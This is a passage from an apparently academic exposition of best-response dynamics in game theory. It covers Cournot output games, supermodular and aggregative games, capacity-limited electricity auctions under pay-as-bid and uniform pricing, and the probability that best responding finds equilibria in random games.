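With three firms, the continuous equilibrium is 3 units each, but simultaneous updating from zero never reaches it. Each firm first chooses 6, because the others produce nothing. Each then chooses 0, because the others produce 12 in total. The firms alternate between 0 and 6 forever. Both outputs are whole numbers, so the cycle is the same on the grid as with continuous output.

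If total output is Q in one round, the three responses add up to 18 − Q in the next, so the total stays the same distance from 9. From (4, 3, 3), for example, the total alternates between 10 and 8. The differences between the firms' outputs halve each round, so the three outputs become nearly equal but keep rising and falling together.

With n firms, the error in the total is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 each round. The equilibrium is therefore stable with two firms and unstable with four or more, while with three the error neither grows nor shrinks. Reghinos Theocharis published this result in 1960 for linear demand, constant unit costs and simultaneous updating. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that Tord Palander had made the argument in Swedish in 1939. Palander's condition for stability was more general, requiring n − 1 times the slope of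 the response function to lie between −1 and 1. In the linear model the slope is −1/2, so only the two-firm case meets this condition.

In the running example with four firms, each firm produces 2.4 units in equilibrium. If all four start at 2.5, they next choose 2.25, then 2.625, then 2.0625, and their distance from equilibrium grows by half each round. Theocharis's formula would eventually give negative outputs. If firms choose zero instead, all four produce nothing in the ninth round and then alternate between 6 and 0. Cánovas and colleagues prove that with five or more firms and equal unit costs, outputs always end up alternating like this unless total output exactly equals its equilibrium value.

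Unequal costs can change the outcome. In one of their examples, the price is 1 minus total output, three firms have a unit cost of 0.8 and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. When all four start from zero output, the high-cost firms drop out and the low-cost firm settles at the monopoly output of 0.4.

One weakness of simultaneous updating as an account of how firms behave is that each firm expects its rivals to repeat their last outputs, even when this expectation is wrong every time, as in the alternation between 0 and 6. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, object that such a model "attributes extreme foolishness to the players". *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) studies markets where some firms follow Cournot's rule of responding to rivals' last outputs and others play the equilibrium output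 or predict their rivals correctly, and recovers Theocharis's threshold as a special case.

### Three firms moving one at a time

Sequential updating avoids the alternation. In the run below, three firms start from zero on the whole-number grid and move in the order 1, 2, 3. The stay-put rule applies, and a firm that must move takes the lower of two tied outputs.

| Firm to move | Others' total | Best responses | Outputs afterwards | Gain in profit | Potential |
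|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | (0, 0, 0) | | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | (6, 0, 0) | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | (6, 3, 0) | 9 | 45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 or 2 | (6, 3, 1) | 2 | 47 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | (4, 3, 1) | 4 | 51 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 or 4 | (4, 3, 1) | 0 | 51 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 or 3 | (4, 3, 2) | 2 | 53 |

In the third round nobody moves, so the iteration stops at (4, 3, 2). The potential in the last column is

P = 12 × total output − the sum of the squared outputs − the sum of the products of all pairs of outputs.

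The terms of P that contain firm i's output qᵢ sum to firm i's profit, 12qᵢ − qᵢ² − qᵢ × (the others' total). When firm i moves alone, the remaining terms stay fixed, so P changes by the same amount as firm i's profit. P is therefore an exact potential, and by the general theorem for finite potential games, sequential updating must stop at an equilibrium. P is a whole number on this grid and never exceeds 54, so the run from zero could not have taken more than 54 moves. The argument holds for production costs of any shape, because each firm's cost depends only on its own output and can be subtracted from P.

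As in the drivers' game, the potential does not rule out cycles when all firms move at once. It equals 0 at both (0, 0, 0) and (6, 6, 6).

P reaches its maximum of 54 at (3, 3, 3), which is also an equilibrium, but the run stops at (4, 3, 2), where P is 53. To get from there to (3, 3, 3), firm 1 must cut its output by one unit and firm 3 must add one. Either change alone leaves the mover's profit the same, so under the stay-put rule neither firm makes it. If a program always chose the lower tied output, even for a firm already playing a best response, firm 1 would drop to 3, firm 3 would then respond with 3, and the iteration would stop at (3, 3, 3).

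The firms are identical, but at (4, 3, 2) they earn 12, 9 and 6. This gap depends on the step size and does not reflect a real advantage of moving early. Under the same rules, the run ends at (3, 3.5, 2.5) with a step of 0.5 and at (3, 3.25, 2.75) with a step of 0.25, and firm 2 produces the most in both cases. With continuous output, the firms choose 6, 3 and 1.5 in the first round and 3.75, 3.375 and about 2.44 in the second, and all three outputs approach 3.

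### How far a grid can move the equilibrium

The equilibria of a grid game can be listed without iteration. On whole numbers, an output q is a best response if it lies within half a unit of (12 − s)/2, that is, if 2q is between 11 − s and 13 − s. Adding s − q to each part and rearranging shows that, in an equilibrium with total output Q, every firm's output must lie between 11 − Q and 13 − Q, with negative limits counted as zero. For three firms, only Q = 9 satisfies this condition. Each firm then produces between 2 and 4 units, so the equilibria are (3, 3, 3) and the six orderings of (4, 3, 2).

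Todd (2013), in *Computation, Multiplicity, and Comparative Statics of Cournot Equilibria in Integers*, builds a fast algorithm on this idea for linear demand and convex quadratic costs, provided that all firms choose multiples of the same unit. For a trial value of total output, the algorithm adds up the lowest outputs the firms could choose in equilibrium and then the highest. If the trial value lies between the two sums, it is an equilibrium total. If not, the sums show whether to try a larger or smaller value. The running time for n firms grows about as fast as n log n, and the algorithm needs no starting profile or order of play.

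Todd also compares the grid equilibria with the equilibrium of the continuous game, which is unique. The number of grid equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of firms, n, but their total outputs take at most two values, one unit apart. A grid equilibrium's total output differs from the continuous total by at most n/2 units, and this bound is tight. An individual firm's output differs by at most n/2 + 1 units, and Todd gives examples with differences of about n/4.

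In one example, 100 firms face a price of 1,101 minus total output, and producing q units costs each firm q + 999.5q². In the continuous equilibrium, each firm produces about half a unit, for a total of just over 52. If firms must produce whole units, the only equilibrium has every firm producing one unit, for a total of 100. The price is then 1,001 and the unit costs 1,000.5, so each firm earns 0.5. If the price is instead 1,001 minus total output, the continuous equilibrium total is just under 48. But with whole units, even a lone producer would lose 0.5 on its first unit, so no firm produces.

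Todd shifts the same examples to higher outputs by adjusting demand and costs, without reducing the gaps, so the discrepancy does not depend on the coarse choice between zero and one unit. The relative error depends on how many steps each firm's output contains compared with the number of firms, and it can be large for a typical firm if there are as many firms as steps in its output. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (2016) extends these bounds to firms that compete in several markets at once.

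### Responses that all move in one direction

The formula for P depends on linear demand. A different guarantee, based on the direction of the responses, also works for many curved demand functions. Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979. In these games, a higher strategy by one player never makes it less attractive for another to choose a higher strategy. Milgrom and Roberts require four conditions for every player:

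1. The strategies are ordered so that every non-empty set of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound among the player's strategies. Mathematicians call such an ordered set a complete lattice.
2. The payoff has a finite upper bound and satisfies continuity conditions along increasing and decreasing sequences of strategies: upper semi-continuity in the player's own strategy and continuity in the others' strategies.
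3. If a strategy has several components, raising one component never reduces the gain from raising another.
4. When the other players move to higher strategies, the player's gain from moving to a higher strategy never falls.

In a finite game where each strategy is a single number, conditions 1 to 3 hold automatically, so the modeller has to check only condition 4. Topkis worked with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded intervals of strategies. He proved that such games have a smallest and a largest pure equilibrium and gave an algorithm for finding them.

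Output games seem to violate condition 4, because a firm gains less from expanding when its rival produces more. Xavier Vives found that, with two firms, reversing the order of one firm's strategies avoids this problem. A higher strategy then means more output for firm 1 but less for firm 2. Moving to a higher strategy now means that firm 2 cuts output, which makes expansion more attractive to firm 1, and condition 4 holds for both firms.

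The highest profile is then (12, 0) and the lowest is (0, 12). Let both firms update simultaneously, and let them break ties toward the end from which they started. From (12, 0), firm 1 takes the larger of two tied outputs and firm 2 the smaller. The profiles run

(12, 0), (6, 0), (6, 3), (5, 3),

and the iteration stops. From (0, 12), with the opposite tie rule, they run

(0, 12), (0, 6), (3, 6), (3, 5).

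In the new order, every move from the top is downward and every move from the bottom is upward. The two sequences of moves end at the highest and lowest equilibria, with (4, 4) between them.

The same reasoning works for any finite supermodular game. From the highest profile, nobody can move up. When some players move down, the others gain no reason to move up, so the next round can only go down too. Since there are finitely many strategies, the process eventually stops at an equilibrium. It cannot pass below any other equilibrium, because as long as the current profile is at least as high as that equilibrium, the players' highest best responses are too. If the runs from the highest and lowest profiles end at the same profile, it is the only pure equilibrium. Sagratella's price-setting firms, whose prices could only rise from their minimum, followed the upward version of this path.

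Vives and Vravosinos (2024) explain in *Strategic complementarity in games* that simultaneous updating moves steadily downward if it starts where no player's lowest best response is above their current strategy, and that a corresponding condition makes it move upward. From other starting profiles it may cycle. For example, Nash's game of matching Left and Right is supermodular if Right counts as higher than Left for both players, but simultaneous updating from (Left, Right) never settles.

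Milgrom and Roberts prove a weaker result that holds from every start. In a finite supermodular game, play eventually remains between the lowest and highest equilibria under a broad class of adjustment processes, including sequential and simultaneous best responding. If the game has a single pure equilibrium, the iteration must therefore reach it. If there are several, the result does not exclude a cycle between them, and in the Left–Right game every profile lies within the two bounds. *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions* (Kukushkin, 2013) shows that, when players move one at a time, at least one finite sequence of best responses leads from each profile to an equilibrium. This requires an ordering condition, which finite supermodular games with single-number strategies satisfy. If the order of play and the choices among ties are random, play therefore reaches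 an equilibrium with probability 1.

Reversing the order does not work for three firms that all compete with one another. Each firm's order is either reversed or not, so at least two of the three have the same direction, and condition 4 fails between those two. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, asks more generally when some ordering of the strategies gives a game the required structure. He finds, with some qualifications, that a game with a unique equilibrium has such an ordering exactly when Cournot's best-response process has no cycles. But this result is of little practical use if, as Vives and Vravosinos note, finding the ordering requires knowing the equilibria first.

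Firms that compete on price often need no reversal, because a higher price from one firm usually makes a higher price more attractive to the others. For differentiated products with constant unit costs, Milgrom and Roberts prove that several standard demand models, including linear demand, have a unique equilibrium. Best responding then converges to it from any start. Their uniqueness proof uses continuous prices, so there may be more than one equilibrium when prices are restricted to a grid.

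### Eliminating strategies that are never worth playing

The bounds on best responding can also be interpreted in terms of strict dominance. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the other players do. Deleting the dominated strategies may make others dominated in the smaller game, so we repeat the deletion until none remain. A game is dominance solvable if this leaves one strategy for each player.

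With two firms and continuous output, a firm never gains by producing more than 6, so we delete all higher outputs. Against a rival that produces at most 6, any output below 3 is worse than 3. Against a rival that produces at least 3, any output above 4.5 is worse than 4.5. The remaining interval shrinks toward 4, and its successive end points are 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, as in the best-response iteration.

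When outputs are whole numbers, the elimination stops before each firm is left with a single output. Outputs from 7 to 12 are eliminated first, then 0, 1 and 2, then 6. Output 5 survives because it ties with 4 as a best response to 3, and 3 survives because it ties with 4 as a best response to 5. This leaves three outputs for each firm and nine profiles, of which only three are equilibria. With the unit cost of 0.1, the ties disappear and the elimination continues until only 4 remains.

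Milgrom and Roberts prove that this agreement holds in every supermodular game. Each player has a largest and a smallest strategy that survive the elimination. The players' largest surviving strategies together form the largest pure equilibrium, and their smallest form the smallest pure equilibrium. A supermodular game with a unique pure equilibrium is therefore dominance solvable.

The game with three firms lacks that structure. Outputs above 6 are still dominated, but no others can be eliminated, because a firm's two rivals can together produce any amount from 0 to 12, and every output from 0 to 6 is a best response to one of these totals. Simultaneous updating alternates between the end points of the remaining range, 0 and 6.

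### When only the others' total matters

Sequential updating converged in the three-firm game because the game had an exact potential, but a game with curved demand generally has none. If the price falls faster as output grows, for example, one more unit from a large firm affects a small firm differently than one more unit from the small firm affects the large one, so the game fails Monderer and Shapley's test for an exact potential.

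Kukushkin (2004), in *Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation*, shows that sequential best-response updating always ends at a pure equilibrium in certain aggregative games, whatever the order of play and however many players there are. In these games, each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and the sum of the others' strategies. The result requires finitely many strategies, each a single number, and payoffs that satisfy one of three "single-crossing" conditions. For output games, it is enough that whenever a higher output is at least as profitable as a lower one against some total from the rivals, it is strictly more profitable against every smaller total.

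This result covers any number of firms choosing from a common grid if the price falls at a constant or increasing rate as total output rises. Costs can take any form, including fixed costs and jumps, because a firm's costs don't affect how its rivals' total output changes the difference in profit between two of its own outputs. A corresponding result holds for games in which every player responds to a higher total with a higher strategy.

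The guarantee is narrower in one respect than that of an exact potential, because it doesn't cover players who improve without choosing the best available output. Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, excludes such moves from the definition of a best-response move and includes the stay-put rule in it. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous updating either. The three-firm game with linear demand meets all the conditions, but its firms alternate between 0 and 6 when they move together.

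The same paper replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum, provided the weights are symmetric. In one example, owners of neighbouring parking lots choose how brightly to light them, and each lot benefits from its neighbours' lamps. Every sequence of best responses over a finite set of lighting levels ends at an equilibrium if light from lot A counts as much at lot B as light from B counts at A, and if each additional unit of light reduces insurance costs by less than the one before.

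A game may have no equilibrium when influence runs in only one direction. *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses* (Kukushkin, 2015) gives an example that amounts to three players who each choose whether to be active. Player 1 wants to be active only if player 2 is not, player 2 only if player 3 is not, and player 3 only if player 1 is not. Each player responds to more activity with less, as firms do in an output game. But if player 1 is active, player 3 is not, so player 2 is, and player 1 should not be. Assuming that player 1 is inactive also leads to a contradiction. In this example the others' choices enter as a list of numbers, one for each player, not as a single total. Firms that plan output for many hours at once, such as the storage operators in a later section, also choose lists of numbers, so Kukushkin's theorem for single-number strategies does not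 cover them directly.

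## Two power plants bidding for demand: a finite game with no pure equilibrium

When firms choose prices instead of output, limits on their capacity can leave a game with no pure equilibrium, so best-response iteration never converges. An auction between two power plants shows this. Each plant can produce up to 60 megawatts (MW) at no cost, and buyers need 100 MW for one hour whatever the price. Each plant bids a whole number from 1 to 10, the lowest price per megawatt-hour at which it will sell. The auctioneer buys from the lower bidder first, so that plant sells 60 MW and the other sells the remaining 40. If the bids are equal, each plant sells 50.

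### When each plant receives its own bid

Under pay-as-bid pricing, a plant's revenue is its own bid times the amount it sells. Only three responses to a rival's bid are worth considering: undercutting it by one, matching it, or bidding the maximum of 10.

| Rival's bid | Revenue from undercutting by one | Revenue from matching | Revenue from bidding 10 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540 | 500 | 500 | 9 |
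| 9 | 480 | 450 | 400 | 8 |
| 8 | 420 | 400 | 400 | 7 |
| 7 | 360 | 350 | 400 | 10 |
| 6 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 10 |
| 5 or less | at most 240 | at most 250 | 400 | 10 |

Only 7, 8, 9 and 10 are ever best responses, so both bids in a pure equilibrium would have to come from these four. Each bid would also have to be the best response to the other, so taking the best response twice would return to the starting bid. But 10 leads to 9 and then to 8, 9 leads to 8 and then to 7, 8 leads to 7 and then to 10, and 7 leads to 10 and then to 9. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

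Suppose plant 1 bids 10, plant 2 bids 9, and plant 1 moves next. The profiles run

(10, 9), (8, 9), (8, 7), (10, 7), (10, 9),

and then repeat forever. The plants undercut each other until one of them bids 7. At that point, the other earns more by selling 40 MW at 10 than by selling 60 MW at 6, and its jump to 10 starts the next round of undercutting. Sequential updating from any other start leads either to this cycle or to its mirror image, with the plants' roles exchanged.

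The cycle depends on the capacity limit. If each plant could produce 100 MW, the higher bidder would sell nothing and would have no reason to return to 10. From (10, 9), the bids would fall to 2, and the iteration would stop at (2, 2) or (1, 1), depending on how the plants break a tie. Joseph Bertrand argued in 1883 that price competition between identical firms drives the price down to cost. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth replied in 1897 that when neither firm can serve the whole market, prices might instead rise and fall without settling. Economists now call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. Limits on transmission lines can remove pure equilibria in a similar way.

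Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord (2004), in *Designing Electricity Auctions*, prove a general version of this result for two suppliers who know demand exactly and may bid any price up to a cap. Each supplier offers its whole capacity at one price, and demand does not respond to price. If the plants are the same size and cost nothing to run, a pay-as-bid auction has no pure equilibrium whenever demand exceeds one plant's capacity but not their combined capacity. The lower bidder always wants to raise its bid toward the higher one, and once the two bids are close, the higher bidder wants to undercut the lower one.

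A coarse grid of bids can create pure equilibria. If the plants may bid only even numbers, a plant that undercuts a bid of 10 must drop to 8, which earns it 480 instead of the 500 from matching. Then (10, 10) is a pure equilibrium, and so is (8, 8). Carvalho, Pedroso and Saraiva, in *Electricity Day-Ahead Markets*, give this as a reason not to restrict bids to a grid. A finer grid only lengthens the cycle. In steps of 0.1, the bids fall from 10 to 6.7 before jumping back.

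### The mixed equilibrium

Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in probabilities. In one such equilibrium, each plant bids 10 with probability 16/41, 9 with probability 4/41 and 8 with probability 21/41, or about 39%, 10% and 51% of the time. To verify it, calculate what a plant expects to earn from each bid against a rival that uses these probabilities:

- Bidding 10: (500 × 16 + 400 × 4 + 400 × 21) / 41 = 18,000/41
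- Bidding 9: (540 × 16 + 450 × 4 + 360 × 21) / 41 = 18,000/41
- Bidding 8: (480 × 16 + 480 × 4 + 400 × 21) / 41 = 18,000/41

All three earn about 439. A bid of 7 would always be lower than the other plant's and would earn 420, and a bid of 6 or less would earn at most 360. So neither plant can gain by changing its probabilities.

The bid frequencies in the cycle are a poor estimate of these probabilities. Across the two plants, the bids 10, 9, 8 and 7 occur equally often in the cycle, but neither plant ever bids 7 in equilibrium. Bidding 7 is the best response to a rival who is certain to bid 8, but in equilibrium the rival bids 8 only about half the time. Over the cycle above, plant 1's revenue averages 400 and plant 2's averages 435, so both earn less than in the mixed equilibrium.

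If the plants could bid any price up to 10, the equilibrium would be easier to derive. Let F(b) be the probability that the rival bids below b. A plant that bids b expects to earn b × (60 − 20F(b)), and this must equal 400 for every bid in use, because a plant that bids 10 is certain to be the higher bidder. Solving for F gives

F(b) = 3 − 20/b, for b between 6⅔ and 10.

The lowest bid, 6⅔, is the price at which selling 60 MW earns the same 400 as selling 40 MW at 10. Bids around 7 now belong to the equilibrium, so they were missing from the whole-number version because of the grid. The grid also raises each plant's expected revenue from 400 to 439, because a plant must lower its bid by a full unit to undercut its rival, instead of by a tiny amount.

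### When both plants receive the higher bid

Many electricity markets use uniform pricing, in which every seller receives the highest accepted bid. Both plants are always needed here, so the higher of their two bids sets the price for all 100 MW. The lower bidder's earnings therefore no longer depend on how far it underbids its rival.

| Rival's bid | Revenue from any lower bid | Revenue from matching | Revenue from bidding 10 | Best responses |
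|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 500 | 500 | 1 to 9 |
| 9 | 540 | 450 | 400 | 1 to 8 |
| 8 | 480 | 400 | 400 | 1 to 7 |
| 7 | 420 | 350 | 400 | 1 to 6 |
| 6 | 360 | 300 | 400 | 10 |
| 5 or less | at most 300 | at most 250 | 400 | 10 |

Pure equilibria now exist. If one plant bids 10 and the other bids 6 or less, the low bidder earns 600 and cannot do better. The high bidder earns 400 and would earn at most 360 by undercutting. The 12 profiles of this kind, six with each plant as the high bidder, are the only pure equilibria, and the price is 10 in all of them. Fabra and colleagues find the same pattern with continuous bids, where one supplier bids the cap and the other bids low enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

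Whether best-response iteration finds one of these equilibria depends on how the program handles ties. Suppose that a plant chooses the highest of its tied best responses whenever it moves. Under the stay-put rule, the run from (10, 9) is

(10, 9), (8, 9), (8, 7), (6, 7), (6, 10).

At (6, 10), plant 1's bid of 6 is already a best response and plant 2 has no better bid than 10, so the iteration stops.

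Now suppose that the program chooses the highest best response on every turn, even for a plant whose current bid is already optimal. At (6, 10), it replaces plant 1's bid of 6 with 9, which earns the same 600. Plant 2 can now gain by undercutting 9, and the run continues

(9, 10), (9, 8), (7, 8), (7, 6), (10, 6), (10, 9),

back to the start. This cycle of ten moves passes through two pure equilibria, (6, 10) and (10, 6), without stopping at either. The payoffs, the starting profile and the order of play are the same as in the run that converged.

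Choosing the lowest best response removes the problem even without the stay-put rule. From (10, 9), plant 1 drops to 1, plant 2 rises to 10, and each plant's lowest best response is then its current bid. With the stay-put rule, sequential updating converges from every starting pair of bids, however the plants break ties when they move. As long as both bids are above 6, each move must undercut the rival, so one plant soon bids 6 or less. The other then bids 10, and neither moves again.

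Simultaneous updating fails more easily. If both plants start with the same bid and follow the same rule, their bids stay equal in every round, so they never reach a pure equilibrium, because any pure equilibrium requires unequal bids.

Carvalho and colleagues ran into the problem of ties in a larger model of a day-ahead market, where producers choose both prices and quantities. One of their two methods, a relaxation algorithm, repeatedly looks for the strategies that maximize the sum of the producers' gains from switching. A producer with zero profit often had many other bids that also earned nothing, and switching among them could keep the algorithm from converging. To address this, they kept a producer's bids unchanged, but only if its profit was zero in two consecutive rounds.

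Their other method is sequential best responding. In an example with five producers, it reached the same allocation of output in all ten runs, after an average of 27 iterations. In one of the final profiles, one accepted bid of about $7.50 per megawatt-hour set the price and every other accepted bid was below one cent, the same division of roles as in the two-plant auction. Because the method searches for best responses with a randomized heuristic, which can miss a better bid, Carvalho and colleagues also checked the price-setting bid against a formula for its optimum.

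### What the pricing rule costs buyers

Buyers in the two-plant auction pay 1,000 in every pure equilibrium under uniform pricing and expect to pay about 878 in the mixed equilibrium under pay-as-bid. With continuous bids, the expected payment under pay-as-bid is 800. Fabra and colleagues prove that pay-as-bid never costs buyers more than uniform pricing in their two-supplier model with known demand. In a numerical example where demand is equally likely to take any value up to total capacity, and suppliers know it when they bid, pay-as-bid lowers expected payments by a third. But if identical suppliers must bid without knowing demand, expected payments are the same under both rules.

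The order of play affects production cost as well as the division of revenue. If plant 2 had a cost of 1 per megawatt-hour, uniform pricing would still have equilibria with either plant as the high bidder. Total production cost would be 40 if plant 2 bid 10 and 60 if plant 1 bid 10. An iteration could stop at either kind of equilibrium, so the market may not use the cheaper plant first even when the iteration converges.

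England and Wales replaced uniform pricing with pay-as-bid in March 2001. The regulator, Ofgem, reported that wholesale prices for round-the-clock supply had fallen by 19% by February 2002. Fabra and colleagues recount that other economists attributed the fall to imports, spare capacity and the sale of power plants to new owners. The debate over the two rules returned with the high energy prices of the 2020s. In *Watt's better?*, Rottner (2026) compares them when suppliers have rising costs and are uncertain about demand, which falls as the price rises. Rottner finds that peak prices are lower under pay-as-bid. A rough calibration to German data, which Rottner calls naive, puts the reduction at 13% and the gain for consumers at 1.2%.

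### One bid for several hours

Uniform pricing does not guarantee a pure equilibrium if the same bids apply at different levels of demand. Suppose each plant submits a single bid that applies to two hours, with demand of 50 MW in the first and 100 MW in the second. In the first hour, the lower bidder meets all the demand and receives its own bid. In the second, both plants sell and receive the higher bid.

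A plant that undercuts a rival's bid r with a bid of a now earns 50a + 60r over the two hours. The most profitable undercut is therefore the smallest one, and the ties disappear. Against a bid of 10, a bid of 9 earns 1,050 and a bid of 6 earns 900. Undercutting remains worthwhile until the rival bids 4, when a bid of 3 earns 390 and a bid of 10 earns 400. The best responses run 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and back to 10, and there is again no pure equilibrium.

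The original electricity pool in England and Wales had this feature, because bids stayed fixed for a whole day while demand varied. Von der Fehr and Harbord (1993), in *Spot Market Competition in the UK Electricity Industry*, modelled the pool as a sealed-bid auction with random demand. Each firm has a fixed capacity and a constant cost per unit, and demand does not respond to price. They concluded that the pool's rules would make prices volatile, push them above marginal cost and lead to inefficient use of plants. They also analysed the unequal pure equilibria that arise when firms know demand. García-Díaz and Marín extend the case of known demand to firms with any mix of plant costs and to buyers who respond to price. They show that the equilibrium price cannot exceed the price in Cournot's output game.

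### Whether real bidders cycle

A computed cycle does not predict how the plants would bid, because in a sealed-bid auction a plant cannot see its rival's new bid before choosing its own. A plant that understood the cycle would also depart from it. If plant 2 could predict that plant 1 was about to bid 8, it would bid 7 immediately instead of bidding 9 first. In the pay-as-bid auction, no pair of fixed, predictable bids can be stable, because there is no pure equilibrium. The cycle under uniform pricing does not imply this, because it disappears when the program keeps bids that are already optimal.

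Prices can cycle in equilibrium if firms take turns and look ahead. Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), study two firms that take turns setting prices on a grid, with each price lasting two periods. The firms sell identical goods, have no capacity limits and maximize their discounted future profits. Each firm's strategy depends only on the other's current price. Maskin and Tirole prove that a price cycle can be an equilibrium if total profit is a strictly concave function of price, the grid is fine enough and the firms are patient enough.

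In one of their examples, production is free, demand is 1 minus the price, and the permitted prices are the multiples of 1/6 from 0 to 1. In the cyclical equilibrium, the firms undercut each other from 5/6 down to 0. At 0, each firm hopes the other will raise its price first, and each randomizes between waiting and jumping back to 5/6. The same market has another equilibrium in which the price settles at 1/2, the monopoly price, because both firms expect a price cut to start a costly price war.

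Ordinary best-response iteration gives a third result in this market. If both firms start at 1/2 and care only about current profit, the first cuts its price to 2/6 and the second cuts to 1/6. The first then matches 1/6, and the iteration stops because a price of zero would earn nothing. Maskin and Tirole's cycle thus comes from concern for future profit. In the two-plant auction, each plant considers only its current revenue, and the cycle comes from limited capacity.

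*Bidding asymmetries in multi-unit auctions* (Crawford, Crespo and Tauchen, 2007) gives some support to equilibrium predictions, using bids from electricity auctions in England and Wales from 1993 to 1995. Its model has no capacity limits and gives each firm several generating units with rising costs, but it also predicts that one firm will set the price while the others bid close to cost. As predicted, the incentive to raise bids had a much stronger effect on the price-setting firm, although other firms also bid above cost. National Power set the price in most high-demand periods on one day in November 1993, and PowerGen did so on one day in October 1995. The plants also exchange roles in the program that re-chooses optimal bids, but they do so because of the tie rule. Crawford and colleagues suggest that real firms may instead take turns as the high bidder because they meet repeatedly.

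Bidders may also need time to reach an equilibrium. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows six years of bidding in a new British market for frequency response, which keeps the grid's frequency stable. Prices eventually settled at a level consistent with equilibrium. This took three to four years, according to Kasberger and Woodward (2025). Before then, models in which firms learn from past play predicted bids better than an equilibrium model. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) finds that firms with large stakes in the Texas spot market bid close to the level that maximized their current profit. Smaller firms raised their asking prices too steeply as the quantity they offered increased, so even a correctly computed best response would have predicted their bids poorly.

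## Games drawn at random: how often best responding finds an equilibrium

Best-response iteration with one player moving at a time always stops in the drivers' game and never stops in the pay-as-bid auction. Neither result shows what to expect from a game with no known structure. One way to find out is to draw games at random and work out how often the iteration finds an equilibrium. That frequency depends heavily on the number of players and, when there are at least three, on whether they move in a fixed order.

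### The experiment

In a random game, each player's payoff at each profile is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The iteration then runs from some starting profile. The choice of distribution does not affect the probability of reaching an equilibrium, because best responses depend only on which payoffs are larger. The starting profile does not affect it either, because payoffs are drawn the same way at every profile.

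A player with m strategies is equally likely to have any of them as the best response to a given combination of the others' strategies. With two players and m strategies each, a profile is therefore a pure equilibrium with probability 1/m². There are m² profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, and this also holds with more players. When there are many players, or at least two players have many strategies, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare and nearly independent events. Since the mean is 1, about 1/e, or 37%, of these games have no pure equilibrium, and about 63% have at least one. Goldberg, Goldman and Newman derived this limit for two players in 1968, and Dresher extended it to more players in 1970.

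### Two players

Only about 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, and with two players, best responding finds one in far fewer. Suppose player 1 has just responded to player 2's starting strategy. Player 2's best response is equally likely to be any of their m strategies. With probability 1/m, it is the strategy player 2 already uses, and the profile is an equilibrium. Otherwise, player 2 switches and player 1 responds in turn. Later in the run, a player may also return to a strategy they abandoned earlier, in which case the run has entered a cycle.

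Heinrich and colleagues turn this reasoning into an exact formula. The probability of reaching a pure equilibrium is

(1/m) × [1 + (1 − 1/m) + (1 − 1/m)² + (1 − 1/m)²(1 − 2/m) + (1 − 1/m)²(1 − 2/m)² + …],

with 2m terms in the brackets. Each term is the probability that the run is still going when the next response is due, and 1/m is the probability that this response confirms an equilibrium.

For m = 2 the formula gives ½ × (1 + ½ + ¼ + 0) = 7/8, which matches a direct count. Each player has a best response to each of the other's two strategies, so there are 16 equally likely patterns. Two of them are the loop from matching pennies, one in each direction, and in the other 14 the iteration always stops.

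As m grows, the probability approaches the square root of π/m. The table compares this limit with the exact values.

| Strategies per player | Games with a pure equilibrium | Runs that reach one | Limit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | not meaningful |
| 10 | 67% | 48% | 56% |
| 100 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

When each player has m = 100 strategies, best responding fails to reach an equilibrium in nearly three-quarters of the games that have one. Each response has a 1/m chance of confirming an equilibrium, but the chance of returning to an abandoned strategy grows as the run continues. A typical run therefore lasts on the order of √m moves before it repeats itself. At m = 100, half of all runs reach an equilibrium or enter a cycle within about 17 moves, far below the maximum of 200 given by the counting argument. When m is large, a run is about as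 likely to end in a cycle of four profiles as at an equilibrium, and the same is true of a cycle of six.

A random order of play does not help here. When the same player gets two turns in a row, the second changes nothing, so the players visit the same profiles as before and take twice as many turns on average.

### Why better responses escape

In better-response play, a player who moves picks at random among all the strategies that would raise their payoff, rather than always choosing the best one. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, prove that, as the number of strategies grows, this process reaches a pure equilibrium in almost every random two-player game that has one, while the share of those games in which best responding reaches one falls toward zero.

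In the game's table, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column. The reason is that a best responder has only one possible move within a row or column, so a run that returns to a row or column it has visited before must repeat itself. A loop of four profiles needs only one best response in each of the two rows and two columns it touches. A random game with 100 strategies per player contains 0.49 such loops on average.

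To trap players who accept any improvement, the loop must contain the two highest payoffs in each of its rows and columns. Otherwise a player will eventually leave for a third strategy. Four-profile traps of this kind are expected about once in 200 million games. Larger traps must meet similar conditions, and if the game has an equilibrium, a trap cannot include any profile from which a player would move directly to it.

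The theorem covers whether play converges, but not how quickly. It also doesn't imply that better responses converge more reliably than best responses in general, since Kukushkin's convergence guarantee for firms choosing output covers only best responses.

### Fixed and random order with three or more players

With at least three players, the order of play makes an extreme difference. Suppose the players move in a fixed rotation, and one of them faces the same combination of the others' strategies as on an earlier turn. That player responds as before, which restores the earlier full profile, and the next player to move is also the same as before. The run is now in a cycle unless it has already reached an equilibrium.

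How soon this happens depends mainly on a number q, the product of all the players' numbers of strategies with the largest left out. Heinrich and colleagues prove that a fixed rotation of n players succeeds with probability at most

6n × √(ln q) / √q,

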